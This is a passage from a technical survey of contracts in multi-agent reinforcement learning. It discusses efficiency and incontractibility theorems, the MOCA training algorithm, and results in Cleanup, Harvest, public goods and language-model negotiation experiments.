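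Like the published proof, this condition covers only one agent deviating from the prescribed policy at a time, so inefficient equilibria can remain. For example, in a single round of the three-agent Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, the next state might show only which agent, if any, acted differently from the other two. This reveals a lone defector, so the condition holds when the prescribed policy is for everyone to cooperate. But if all three defect, the next state identifies nobody, and an agent that switches to cooperating becomes the odd one out and pays the fine. Universal defection is therefore an equilibrium under every contract of this kind that deters lone defectors, and a larger fine makes it more stable. To guarantee that every equilibrium is efficient, a designer needs a next state that identifies every agent that deviated, however many did so at once.

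### When chance hides the deviator

Random events can make it impossible to tell from the next state which agent departed from the agreed behavior. Suppose two agents each look after one stretch of a river. Cleaning a stretch lowers its agent's reward by 3 and raises the chance that the stretch is clean at the next step from 0.4 to 0.9. Each clean stretch gives each agent a reward of 4. Cleaning a stretch therefore adds 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the pair's expected reward, which is more than the 3 lost. But the agent that cleans gets only 2 of that 4, so without a contract neither agent cleans.

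Deviations can't be detected here, since a stretch can be dirty whether or not its agent cleaned it. A contract can still work if the next state shows which stretch is dirty. If an agent pays the other a fine $F$ whenever its own stretch is dirty, failing to clean raises its expected payment by $0.5F$. The agent needs an additional incentive of 1, so any fine above 2 is enough. Agents sometimes pay the fine even though they cleaned, but that doesn't matter to an agent that maximises expected reward. Holmstrom's repairer, by contrast, dislikes risk, which makes such incentives expensive.

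If the next state shows only how many stretches are clean, no contract can get both agents to clean. Each agent needs an additional incentive of at least 1, but transfers sum to zero, so any incentive the contract gives one agent is taken from the other. The proposer can still get one agent to clean. If agent 2 transfers slightly more than 2 to agent 1 per clean stretch, agent 1 cleans and agent 2 does not. Welfare is then 7.4, compared with 6.4 without a contract and 8.4 if both clean. A contract that could refer to actions would achieve 8.4 with a fine of just over 1 for not cleaning.

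The supplement to *Contractual Chains* by Watson (2024) includes a game with a similar ambiguity. The enforcer can verify only whether everyone complied, so it has to respond the same way whoever deviates. When the players can contract only in pairs, no equilibrium leads to efficient play.

### Contracts with a single number

In their experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues used contract spaces far smaller than those in the theorem. They fixed the form of the contract for each game in advance and let the agents choose only one number.

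| Game | Situation | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent cooperates or defects | A defector pays the others |
| Public goods | Each agent decides how much to invest in a shared fund | An agent pays the others for investing less |
| Harvest | Apples regrow only near other apples | An agent pays the others for eating an apple with fewer than four neighbouring apples |
| Cleanup | Apples grow only if somebody cleans the river | The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes |
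| Emergency Merge | Cars and an ambulance approach a point where traffic merges | The ambulance pays the cars for staying behind it |

In Cleanup, the contract can transfer at most 0.2 reward per piece of waste removed. At that maximum, an agent has to remove five pieces to earn as much as it would from one apple, and in a five-agent game each of the other four agents gives up 0.05 per piece.

In Harvest, the fine for eating a sparse apple can be as high as 10. An apple is worth 1, so any fine above 1 exceeds the reward and effectively prohibits eating it. A proposer that chose the fine at random would pick a prohibitive one 90% of the time.

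The agents need little exploration because the designer already knew that the river needs cleaning and that sparse apples need protecting, and built these remedies into the contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that they engineered the contracts by hand and that a more flexible contract space would be harder to learn. The reported welfare therefore shows how well agents use a remedy the designer has supplied, not whether they could discover it themselves.

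Fixing the form of the contract can also rule out the best policy. In the last few steps of a Harvest episode, apples have almost no time to regrow, so the agents would do best to eat every apple they can reach, including the sparse ones. A constant fine above 1 stops them from eating the sparse ones. To permit the final harvest, the contract would have to refer to the time remaining.

### Prices without signing transfers

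None of these contract spaces includes a signing transfer, so the number in the contract has to both change how agents behave and divide the gains. The proposer may choose it mainly to divide the gains.

Suppose a proposer can pay its neighbour for up to two units of cleaning. The first unit costs the neighbour 1 and the second costs it 3, and each brings the proposer 4. The proposer has two prices to choose from:

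| Price per unit | Units cleaned | Neighbour's payoff | Proposer's payoff | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The higher price is better for the pair, but the proposer offers the lower one because it would have to pay the higher price on both units, including the one it could have had for 1.5. With a signing transfer, the proposer could offer 3.5 and ask the neighbour to pay just under 3 on signing. The neighbour would still gain slightly, and the proposer would end up with almost 4, so it would choose the higher price.

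Adding a signing transfer to a one-number contract space is therefore an easy improvement in principle. The agents have only a few more numbers to learn, and the proposer has a reason to choose the price that maximises welfare. But the transfer also lets the proposer demand a lot from the responder, which is a problem if the designer cares about how the agents divide the gains.

### Why richer spaces raise welfare

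Haupt and colleagues show that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare, even when agents observe only part of the state. This guarantee is weaker than the efficiency theorem because it only compares contract spaces and doesn't imply that any of them achieves the highest possible welfare.

A simple argument shows why more choice can help when the proposer can add any signing transfer. As in the proof of the efficiency theorem, the proposer then keeps whatever is left after the responders get their rejection values. It therefore picks the contract with the highest $W(\theta)$, the welfare that the agents achieve after signing contract $\theta$. If a designer enlarges the contract space from $\Theta$ to $\Theta'$, every old contract is still available, and so

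$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta'} W(\theta) \ge \max_{\theta \in \Theta} W(\theta).$$

The argument holds whatever the agents can see during play. But it assumes that they have the same information when they negotiate, so that the proposer knows what each responder will accept. It also assumes that adding new contracts doesn't change how the agents would play under the old ones or without a contract. If the agents switch to a different equilibrium when new contracts are added, welfare could fall.

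When there are no signing transfers, a longer menu can lower the agents' total welfare even if nothing else changes. In the cleaning example, if 3.5 is the only price, the proposer offers it because a payoff of 1 is better than nothing, and welfare is 4. If the designer adds a price of 1.5, the proposer switches to it and welfare falls to 3. The same could happen in the experimental games, so widening a range of prices there may not raise welfare.

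### States that a contract cannot tell apart

Sometimes circumstances limit a contract, rather than the designer's wish for a short menu. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study contracts that cannot distinguish between all the relevant states. They draw on the economics of incomplete contracts, which are agreements that don't cover everything that might happen.

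Their model divides the possible states of the world into cells. A mechanism can include transfers, fines, restrictions and recommendations. It may depend on which cell the true state is in, but not on the state itself. They call a cell incontractible if no single combination of actions maximises welfare in every state it contains.

Suppose a river is equally likely to contain toxic waste or harmless algae, and a contract can refer only to whether the river is dirty. Removing toxic waste lowers the cleaner's reward by 4 and raises its neighbour's by 6. Removing algae lowers the cleaner's reward by 3 and raises the neighbour's by 1. The agents would do best to remove only the toxic waste, which would raise their combined reward by 1 on average.

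No price for cleaning a dirty river achieves this:

| Price for cleaning | What the cleaner removes | Average gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Nothing | 0 |
| Between 3 and 4 | Algae only | −1 |
| Above 4 | Toxic waste and algae | 0 |

Huang and colleagues measure this kind of loss with a cooperation gap. For a mechanism $M$, it is the average difference between the highest possible welfare $W^*(\omega)$ in state $\omega$ and the welfare of the best equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach:

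$$\Delta(M) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[W^*(\omega) - \max_{a \in \mathrm{NE}(M,\omega)} W(a,\omega)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{NE}(M,\omega)$ is the set of Nash equilibria under the mechanism. Their main theorem shows that the gap is positive for every mechanism that satisfies a condition they call strict incontractibility. Since the formula uses the best equilibrium, the loss does not come from agents settling on a worse one.

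The theorem follows almost immediately from that condition, which a mechanism satisfies if, with positive probability, the world is in a state where no welfare-maximising combination of actions is an equilibrium. Average welfare is then below the optimum. Because the model has finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest possible loss, so the same positive lower bound applies to all such mechanisms. Someone building a contract space will find it harder to determine whether the condition holds in their own game.

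An incontractible cell doesn't always cause a loss. If toxic waste cost the cleaner 3 to remove and algae cost 4, a price of 3.5 would lead it to remove only the toxic waste. The contract still couldn't refer to the type of waste, but the cleaner's own costs would lead it to the right choice. Huang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that a mechanism produces the same game in every state of a cell. When a contract can't distinguish two states, a designer can therefore check whether the agents can, and whether their private costs would lead them to act correctly.

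### Why the two theorems agree

The efficiency theorem shows that contracts always lead to the best outcome, while the cooperation gap shows that they can't. Both results can hold because they make opposite assumptions about what a contract can refer to. In the efficiency theorem, the contract can refer to every state and every joint action, so each state is in effect its own cell. Huang and colleagues state that their condition fails when everything is contractible, or when unbounded transfers can depend on the right outcome.

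The toxic river illustrates both exceptions. If the contract could refer to the type of waste, it could pay 4.5 for removing toxic waste and nothing for algae. Alternatively, it could leave out waste and pay the cleaner 4.5 only when the neighbour's harvest rises by 6. Huang and colleagues regard complete contractibility as unrealistic. That is fair for agreements between firms, but a simulator can give a contract access to every variable in the game. The weight to give each theorem therefore depends on where the agents will operate.

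Huang and colleagues propose making the agents themselves care about others. A prosocial agent in their model maximises

$$u_i + \lambda W,$$

where $u_i$ is its own payoff, $W$ is welfare and $\lambda$ is the weight it gives to welfare. With no contract at all, removing toxic waste changes this quantity by $-4 + 2\lambda$, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 2 does it. Removing algae changes it by $-3 - 2\lambda$, so no such agent bothers. Prosociality closes the gap here because the agent acts on information that the contract can't use. If the cleaner couldn't tell toxic waste from algae either, caring about its neighbour wouldn't help.

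Even fully prosocial agents can have inefficient equilibria. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, two agents hunting hares have welfare of 4. If only one switches to the stag, welfare falls to 2, so agents that care only about welfare may keep hunting hares. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a social dilemma as a situation in which cooperating raises welfare whatever the others do.

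### Hidden effort between language models

Huang and colleagues tested the cooperation gap with five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B. Each model played 30 scenarios of the Prisoner's Dilemma and 30 of Stag Hunt. In the simpler version of each game, the models chose only whether to cooperate. In the other version, they also chose between high and low effort, but contracts could not refer to effort.

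The models discussed a contract and adopted it by majority vote. In the enforced condition, a separate coding agent turned the text into a Python program that applied the terms. In the unenforced condition, the models were told that nothing would enforce the agreement.

With enforced contracts and hidden effort, models instructed to maximise their own payoff fell 60 points short of the best possible welfare in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 68 points short in Stag Hunt, on a 100-point scale. Without hidden effort, the gap was 16 points in both games, not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.36). The contracts did affect cooperation, which they could refer to even when effort was hidden. The models then cooperated 82% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 98% in Stag Hunt, but often with low effort.

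The instructions made a large difference. These are the average welfare scores with hidden effort, as a percentage of the best possible:

| Game and contract | Told to maximise own payoff | No such instruction | Told to maximise the group's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, enforced | 39 | 87 | 100 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, unenforced | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, none | 0 | 9 | 100 |
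| Stag Hunt, enforced | 32 | 82 | 98 |
| Stag Hunt, unenforced | 17 | 94 | 100 |
| Stag Hunt, none | 15 | 28 | 100 |

The middle column complicates the conclusion that contracts leave a large gap. Models without an instruction either way did poorly with no contract but came close to the best outcome with one, even though the contract could not reward effort. Unenforced agreements worked at least as well for these models as enforced ones, so incentives can't explain the improvement. Making an agreement seems to have changed how they behaved. The theory concerns agents that pursue only their own payoff, and the left-hand column is the relevant one for reinforcement learners trained on their own reward.

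Hidden effort also affected payoffs in these games, so a contract that could refer to payoffs as well as moves might recover some of the missing information, much as the downstream harvest reveals the type of waste in the river. Before concluding that an action is incontractible, a designer should check whether a contract could refer to its effects instead.

### Overly strict rules in a fishing commons

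In a second set of experiments, Huang and colleagues had models fish from a shared pond every month. The stock grew back at a fixed rate in some runs and at a random rate in others. The models could agree on rules such as catch limits, and when a contract was enforced, the software cut any excessive catch down to the limit.

When the growth rate was fixed and known, the models could have written the best possible contract, so the theorem about incontractible states doesn't explain their poor results. They set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain. With all-selfish groups and a fixed growth rate, efficiency was 0.65 under enforced contracts and 0.84 without a contract. The fish lasted 8.3 months on average instead of 6.2, but the models left too many uncaught. Huang and colleagues point out that such caution would make sense only if the game went on forever. A constant fine causes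 the same problem in the last steps of Harvest.

The models also rarely corrected their mistakes. They renegotiated in only 12.2% of the rounds in which the contract in force was provably inefficient. Emergency limits stayed in place after the stock had recovered. Across all levels of prosociality, enforced contracts reduced the total catch by about 28 when growth was fixed and made no clear difference when growth was random. Unenforced agreements raised the catch by about 30 in both cases.

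These results give a reason besides learning speed to keep the contract space small. The models could write almost any rule, and they chose a bad one and kept it. A designer who knew the growth rate could have offered a few sensible limits, much as Christoffersen and colleagues did with fines in Harvest. Enforcement made the error worse because the models could no longer ignore a limit that was too low. Selfish models still tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds under enforced contracts.

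Moving from the least to the most prosocial setting raised the total catch by about 120 and made the fish last about four months longer. But Huang and colleagues made the models prosocial by instructing them in the prompt to maximise the group's total catch. The experiment shows that language models can follow this instruction and improve the group's results, but it doesn't show that developers can train the disposition into a model or that it would survive contrary instructions from a user. Huang and colleagues suggest changing the model's weights or internal activations instead, and acknowledge that a single selfish agent can cause a prosocial group to collapse.

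## Training agents to propose, accept and act under contracts

The augmented game is itself a Markov game, so a designer can train agents on it with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Christoffersen and colleagues call this vanilla contracting. They use PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected and limits how much each update changes the policy. Each agent learns to negotiate and play at the same time, and maximises only its own reward after transfers. Vanilla contracting worked well in simple games but less well in Cleanup with four or eight agents.

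### How a proposer gives up on a good contract

The value of a contract depends on how the agents behave under it, and early in training they have not yet learned to respond well. Suppose four agents play Cleanup, and agent 1 proposes a contract that pays an agent 0.15 for each piece of waste it removes, with the other three each contributing 0.05. Agent 4 has barely learned to clean and removes only 60 pieces in an episode, too few for any apples to grow. Agent 1 pays 3 and eats nothing, but it would have paid nothing if it had offered zero. PPO therefore shifts agent 1's offers towards zero, although all four agents would gain from a price of 0.15 if they knew how to respond to it. Lower offers also give agent 4 less reason to practise cleaning.

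The proposer may never go back to the better price. In these experiments, the agents chose numbers by sampling from a normal distribution with a learned mean and spread. If agent 1's offers have settled around 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a price of 0.15 is 6.5 standard deviations away, and agent 1 would make such a high offer less than once in a billion episodes. Even if agent 4 later became good at cleaning, agent 1 wouldn't find out what the higher price was now worth.

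Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that this early bias may explain the poor results, but they did not test it separately. The number of proposals may also matter. Ten million steps of Cleanup, at 1,000 steps per episode, include only 10,000 proposals. Prisoner's Dilemma episodes last a few steps, so a training run of one million steps includes hundreds of thousands of proposals.

### MOCA

Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA) separates learning to play from learning to negotiate. The name comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns to pursue many objectives. In MOCA, each contract gives the agents a different objective by changing their rewards.

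In the first phase, the software draws a contract at random for each episode and enforces it without requiring the agents to accept it. The agents learn to act under the contract, and their rewards provide an estimate of $V_i(s_0, \theta)$, the value of contract $\theta$ to agent $i$. Poor early results don't make a contract less likely to be drawn later. In the second phase, the software freezes the agents' policies for acting under contracts and trains only their policies for proposing and accepting them.

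```
Inputs: a Markov game; a contract space Θ that includes the null contract ∅;
        a distribution P over Θ; the number of sampled responders ν;
        the number of episodes E

initialise a policy for every agent

PHASE 1: learn to act under contracts
repeat 0.9 × E times:
    draw a contract θ from P
    play one episode with θ in force
    update every agent's play on its own reward plus transfers

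freeze every agent's play under every contract

PHASE 2: learn to propose and accept
repeat 0.1 × E times:
    the proposer draws θ from its proposal policy
    pick ν responders at random
    q = product of their probabilities of accepting θ
    with probability q put θ in force, otherwise put ∅ in force
    play one episode with the frozen policies
    update proposals and acceptances, each agent on its own reward

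return the policies
```

(The published pseudocode multiplies the acceptance probabilities of all agents. The accompanying text explains that only the sampled responders count, and the version above follows the text.)

The proof of the efficiency theorem follows the same order, first establishing how agents would play under each contract and then which contracts they would sign. But MOCA can't guarantee that play in the first phase reaches an equilibrium, or a good one where there are several. If the agents learn a wasteful way to play under some contract, they can only learn to choose a different contract in the second phase.

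### One Cleanup contract, from first draw to signature

The first time the software draws a price of 0.15, agent 4 removes 60 pieces and agent 1 loses 3, as before. This time the loss doesn't affect future offers, because agent 1 isn't making any. The software keeps drawing prices between 0 and 0.2, including many near 0.15, and each agent sees the current price alongside its other observations. Agent 4 gradually learns that cleaning is worthwhile when the price is high.

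Suppose that by the end of the first phase, agent 4 removes 400 pieces per episode at this price while each of the other three eats 100 apples. Agent 4 earns 400 × 0.15 = 60. The others pay 20 each and keep 80. Under the null contract nobody cleans and everyone gets 0.

The software now freezes this behaviour, and agent 1 starts making offers. When it offers 0.15, the software picks two of the three responders, say agents 2 and 4. Each currently accepts with probability 0.5, so the contract takes effect with probability 0.25. Agents 2 and 4 earn rewards of 80 and 60 in episodes with the contract and 0 without it, so both learn to accept more often. Agent 1 learns to compare offers. If agent 4 cleans no more at 0.2 than at 0.15, offering 0.2 leaves agent 1 with about 73 instead of 80, so agent 1 has no reason to make the higher offer.

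Because the agents' play is now fixed, each transfer amount has a stable value. The proposer faces a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. This is much easier than learning in a game where everybody's behaviour keeps changing.

### Why only two responders vote

A vote affects a responder's reward only if everyone else whose vote counts accepts. Suppose there are $m$ responders, each of the others accepts with probability $p$, and agent $i$ would gain $G_i$ from the contract. If all of them vote, switching from refusal to acceptance raises agent $i$'s expected reward by

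$$p^{\,m-1} G_i.$$

If the software samples $\nu$ responders, agent $i$ is among them with probability $\nu/m$, and only $\nu - 1$ other votes count. The average effect is then

$$\frac{\nu}{m}\, p^{\,\nu-1} G_i.$$

With eight agents there are seven responders. The table gives the effect of one vote as a share of the gain:

| Probability that each other responder accepts | All seven vote | Two sampled |
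|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.029 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.143 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.257 |

When acceptance is rare, a full vote gives a responder almost nothing to learn from, because the variation in apple counts is much larger than the effect of its vote. Sampling two responders makes the effect large enough to detect. When the acceptance probability is above about 0.78, the full vote gives a stronger signal than sampling two responders.

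Christoffersen and colleagues introduced the sampling to help agents explore the contract space, and reported that $\nu = 2$ performed well in all their games. Sampling two responders doesn't remove the equilibrium in which everyone refuses, since neither can change the outcome if the other always refuses. Setting $\nu = 1$ would remove this equilibrium, because the single sampled responder would decide whether the contract is accepted.

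Sampling weakens the veto, however. Suppose a contract makes one of seven responders worse off and benefits the rest. With $\nu = 2$, the software leaves that responder out of the vote five times in seven, so the proposer can learn to offer a contract that would always fail if every responder voted. Signing transfers would make this easier, because they let a proposer single out one agent. A designer can increase $\nu$ as acceptance becomes more common, but should still test the finished agents with every responder voting.

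### Settings

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO, from the software library RLlib |
| Number of agents | 2, 4 or 8 |
| Training length | 1 million steps for the Prisoner's Dilemma and public goods, 10 million for the other games |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps in Cleanup and Harvest, up to 200 in Emergency Merge |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |
| Steps per update | 64,000 in an example configuration, 32,000 for Harvest |
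| Split between phases | Nine-tenths playing, one-tenth negotiating |
| Responders sampled | 2 |

The step counts per update come from the Algorithmic Alignment Lab's published code, where the user sets the size of the neural networks. RLlib's default of two hidden layers with 256 units each is a reasonable start, because the agents in these experiments observe a short list of features, such as the position of the nearest apple, rather than an image. For the longer games, Christoffersen and colleagues give 10 million steps in their description of the training but 5 million in the caption to their final comparison, so 10 million is the safer number to plan for when reproducing the results.

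They call the nine-tenths split arbitrary, and it may leave too little time for negotiation. Of 10,000 Cleanup episodes, 1,000 fall in the second phase. At 64,000 steps per update, each update uses 64 episodes, so the agents would get about 16 updates in which to learn what to propose and accept. Each of those episodes contains just one negotiation, so smaller batches make sense in this phase. Another option is to use the value estimates from the first phase in place of new episodes. A responder's expected reward is

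$$q\,V_i(s_0, \theta) + (1-q)\,V_i(s_0, \varnothing),$$

which the software can calculate directly.

The distribution $P$ should be chosen as carefully as the learning rate. It should give the null contract its own positive probability, because play without a contract determines every rejection value, and a uniform draw from a continuous range has zero probability of producing a price of exactly zero. The problem is worse in Harvest, where most random fines are prohibitive, so agents get little practice in the conditions they would face after a refusal. Their inexperience can make refusal look too attractive, since unskilled agents can gather more than skilled ones, as in the commons game.

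Random draws can also waste practice. In the public goods game, each of $N$ agents invests an amount $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and gets

$$R_i = \frac{1.2}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j - a_i,$$

while the contract makes it pay $\theta(1 - a_i)$ to the others. Investing one more unit changes its payoff by $1.2/N - 1 + \theta$, so it should invest everything if $\theta$ exceeds $1 - 1.2/N$ and nothing if $\theta$ is lower. With eight agents the threshold is 0.85. The contract space runs from 0 to 1.2, so about 71% of uniform draws teach the agents to invest nothing. Vanilla contracting did better than MOCA in this game, especially in larger groups. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that the best policy is so easy to carry out that some agents find it early under a good contract, and the proposer then benefits from concentrating on that contract.

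The discount factor affects negotiation as well as play. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 300 steps carry 95% of the weight when an episode's value is calculated from its start. A proposer trained on discounted reward therefore gains little from making the apples last until step 1,000, although researchers usually report the total reward for the whole episode. MOCA's second phase uses the reward from a full episode, and the designer has to decide whether to discount it.

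### Diagnosing a failed run

Total reward alone doesn't show why contracting failed. It is also misleading during MOCA's first phase, because it averages over good and bad contracts drawn at random, so Christoffersen and colleagues left MOCA out of their training curves. A more useful test is to impose a series of contracts on the trained agents without a vote and record each agent's reward and behaviour under each contract.

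| Symptom | Result when contracts are imposed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The proposer offers nothing, or a price near zero | Some contract that responders accept would give the proposer more | The proposer gave up on it too early |
| The proposer offers nothing, or a price near zero | No contract gives the proposer more | The agents never learned to respond, or the contract space has no useful contract |
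| Responders refuse everything | They would gain from some offers | Their votes rarely affected their rewards |
| Responders refuse everything | They would lose from every offer | Refusal is correct, and the terms are too harsh |
| Agents sign but play as before | Behaviour is the same at the lowest and highest prices | The agents can't see the price, or the price is too low to matter |

A high acceptance rate can hide the first of these failures. If the proposer always offers a price of 0.001, responders lose almost nothing by accepting, so they sign nearly every contract. The designer should also record the average price and the total transfers. In Cleanup, a signed contract with few transfers means hardly anyone is cleaning.

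If agents sign a contract but play as before, the cause may be the scale of the inputs. A price between 0 and 0.2 may have little effect on a neural network whose other inputs are grid coordinates that can exceed 10. Rescaling the price to between 0 and 1 is an easy fix. If the agents respond to high prices but not yet to moderate ones, longer training in the first phase helps.

The code from Algorithmic Alignment Lab includes an optional solver that helps separate bad negotiation from bad play. The solver replaces the learned negotiation and uses the agents' frozen value functions to find the highest-welfare contract that every agent would accept. If welfare is high with the solver and low without it, the agents have learned to play but not to negotiate. Because the solver chooses for the group, its result doesn't show that a self-interested agent would propose the same contract. In the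 earlier example with cleaning prices of 1.5 and 3.5, the proposer preferred the lower price, but the solver would pick the higher one. The solver may also pick a contract whose value the network has overestimated, so the designer should run the agents under the chosen contract before trusting the result.

### Who controls the training

Every agent under MOCA maximises its own reward, and no central controller chooses its actions. Christoffersen and colleagues list decentralized training among their paper's keywords, but one party has to run the training schedule. That party imposes contracts that nobody agreed to, simultaneously stops all agents from updating how they play, reads their acceptance probabilities and decides whose votes count. Their code also has an option to give all agents the same policy.

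MOCA assumes that all the agents follow the same training procedure. A company training its own fleet of robots can ensure this, but the assumption is a serious obstacle if the agents belong to competing firms. A firm might keep training its agent after the others have frozen theirs, so that it learns to exploit them. It could also program its agent to refuse modest offers throughout the second phase, until the proposer had learned to make generous ones. MOCA has no way to prevent either tactic.

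### Other ways to train contracting agents

In a small enough game, agents can learn to negotiate contracts while they learn to act under them. In the recommendation-letter experiments of *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, a professor (the Sender) proposes a price for its advice at the start of each 50-interaction episode. Over 4,000 episodes, the Receiver came to accept nearly every offer. Its acceptance rate was especially high for the contracts the Sender proposed most often, and higher for costly contracts than for cheap ones. The paper hypothesizes that a higher price shifts more of the risk to the Sender. Practice could also explain the pattern, because a Receiver learns little about contracts it rarely sees. Imposing the rare contracts on the trained Receiver would help distinguish these explanations.

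*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead alternates between optimising the principal's policy and the agent's. Holding either one fixed turns the other's task into an ordinary single-agent problem. With full knowledge of the game and exact optimisation in every round, the method finds a subgame-perfect equilibrium of a game with $T$ steps in at most $T + 1$ rounds. A 1,000-step episode could therefore need up to 1,001 rounds, which would take a lot of computation if each one meant training a neural network. Unlike MOCA, the method re-optimises the agent's policy after the contracts have changed, so it can correct early mistakes.

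*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) criticises contracting methods for treating the other agents as part of the environment. A proposer trained that way learns how an offer affects acceptance only by trying offers and observing the results. The paper's method, differentiable commitment learning, calculates how a small change in one agent's proposal would change the others' decisions to commit, and it outperformed the contracting baselines. However, its agents commit to plans of action rather than transfers, so they don't have to learn how to respond to new incentives after signing, which is the problem MOCA's first phase was designed to solve. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the better learning signal.

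Complicated contracts are still impractical to learn from random draws. With a single price, 9,000 practice episodes cover 100 values an average of 90 times each. A contract with ten terms, each either high or low, has 1,024 versions, so the same number of episodes covers each version fewer than nine times on average. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that agents in earlier reinforcement learning work only bargain over the parameter of a fixed contract. Its own agents are language models, which can write their own terms.

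## What the experiments found in Cleanup, Harvest and other games

Contracts raised total reward in nearly every social dilemma that Christoffersen and colleagues tested. Agents trained with MOCA usually did at least as well as a central controller trained to maximise welfare, although that controller is a weaker benchmark than it appears. MOCA fell short of the controller in one game. In another, two selfish agents did about as well without a contract.

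### How the comparison worked

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* compared five training methods in five games, with groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents.

| Method | Who chooses the actions | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | One central controller | Welfare |
| Separate training | Each agent | Its own reward |
| Gifting | Each agent, which can also give away reward at every step | Its own reward |
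| Vanilla contracting | Each agent, learning to negotiate and play together | Its own reward after transfers |
| MOCA | Each agent, learning to play first and negotiate later | Its own reward after transfers |

With five independent runs for each combination of game, group size and method, this comes to 375 runs.

The researchers tried to test gifting fairly. An agent could give away as much as the largest transfer a contract allowed, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they added a step after the agents' moves so that agents could give gifts. In Emergency Merge they lowered the gift limit to 10 per step because gifting worked better with the lower limit.

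In Harvest, each agent saw a short list of features: the positions of the nearest apple and the nearest other agent, the number of apples nearby and in total, and how many apples each agent had just eaten.

These features save computation and also suit the contracts. The Harvest contract fines an agent for eating an apple with few others around it, and the count of nearby apples largely indicates when the fine applies. An agent that saw only an image would have to learn to recognize those situations itself. The Algorithmic Alignment Lab's code includes image-based versions of both games, so anyone can test how much the features matter.

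Christoffersen and colleagues present welfare in charts, without a table of values. The methods ranked as follows:

| Game | MOCA against joint training | MOCA against separate training and gifting | Vanilla contracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Equal or better | Far better | Also reached the optimum |
| Public goods | Worse, especially in larger groups | Far better | At least as good as joint training |
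| Harvest | Similar with two agents, otherwise equal or better | Similar to separate training with two agents, otherwise better | Fell behind MOCA as the game got harder |
| Cleanup | Similar with two agents, otherwise equal or better | Better | Fell behind MOCA in larger groups |
| Emergency Merge | Similar | Better | Similar to MOCA |

### Games with a single move

The experiments use a Prisoner's Dilemma for any number of agents $n$. Each agent gets $n$ if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. In a mixed group, cooperators get 0 and defectors get $n+1$. The contract fines each defector up to $n$, split equally among the other agents.

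The payoffs in this game and in public goods are simple enough to calculate the optimum exactly:

| Agents | Prisoner's Dilemma, all defect | Prisoner's Dilemma, one cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma, all cooperate | Public goods, nobody invests | Public goods, all invest fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 16 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 8 | 63 | 64 | 0 | 1.6 |

Christoffersen and colleagues found that contracting reached the optimum in the Prisoner's Dilemma at all three group sizes. In the largest group, however, welfare is almost the same whether all eight agents cooperate or seven of them defect.

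That second outcome is also stable under the contract. With a fine of 2, the lone cooperator collects 2 from the others' fines and would get only 1 by defecting. Each defector gets about 8.7 and would get about 1.7 by cooperating. Even the maximum fine of 8 doesn't change this, because switching to cooperation in a mixed group lowers a defector's reward by 9 before fines. A proposer that defects may prefer this outcome, since full cooperation would give it only 8. A replication should therefore measure the number of cooperators as well as the total reward. With two agents, this problem doesn't arise, because any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant.

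The paper covers Stag Hunt in an appendix, not the main comparison. Average welfare would be a poor measure of success in this game because selfish agents can reach the good equilibrium without a contract. With the payoffs used earlier, if three of five runs end with the stag (welfare 8) and two with hares (welfare 4), average welfare is 6.4, which no run produced. Reporting how many runs reached each outcome is more informative.

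MOCA's clearest unfavourable result came in the public goods game. Its agents did much better than selfish or gifting agents but worse than the central controller, and the gap with the controller was most noticeable in larger groups. Vanilla contracting did not fall short of the controller, so in a simple game it makes sense to train agents with both methods.

### Harvest and Cleanup

MOCA had an advantage in the larger versions of Harvest and Cleanup, where, with four or eight agents, it matched or exceeded joint training and did better than separate training and gifting. Vanilla contracting could match or exceed joint training in an easy version of Cleanup but not in the harder ones.

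With only two agents in Harvest, separate training did about as well as MOCA and better than joint training. Christoffersen and colleagues attribute this to the width of the grid, which lets the agents avoid interacting directly. An agent that leaves apples to regrow will probably be the one that eats them later, so it has reason to hold back even without a contract. A contract can add little when there is hardly a dilemma to resolve, but the result suggests that negotiation did no harm.

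The paper also describes two-agent Cleanup as a mild dilemma, but a chart caption and the main text give different results for it. According to the caption, separate training did better than joint training in both Cleanup and Harvest. The main text reports that joint training kept up with MOCA in both games, while separate training did so only in Harvest.

A wide grid is also a less convincing explanation for Cleanup, where every apple depends on the same river. A better explanation may be that a cleaner in a small group gets a larger share of the apples it produces. Suppose an agent gives up one apple to clean the river, and this makes three more grow, which all the agents share equally. The cleaner gets 1.5 apples in a group of two, which is a net gain, but only 0.375 in a group of eight, which is a net loss. Two agents can still face a dilemma in some versions of Cleanup, since purely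 selfish learners did worst of all the methods in the two-agent version described earlier.

### Letting an ambulance through

In Emergency Merge, an ambulance drives behind a group of slower cars towards a merge. Each car loses 1 per step on the road, while the ambulance loses 100. The cars' top speed is a quarter of the ambulance's.

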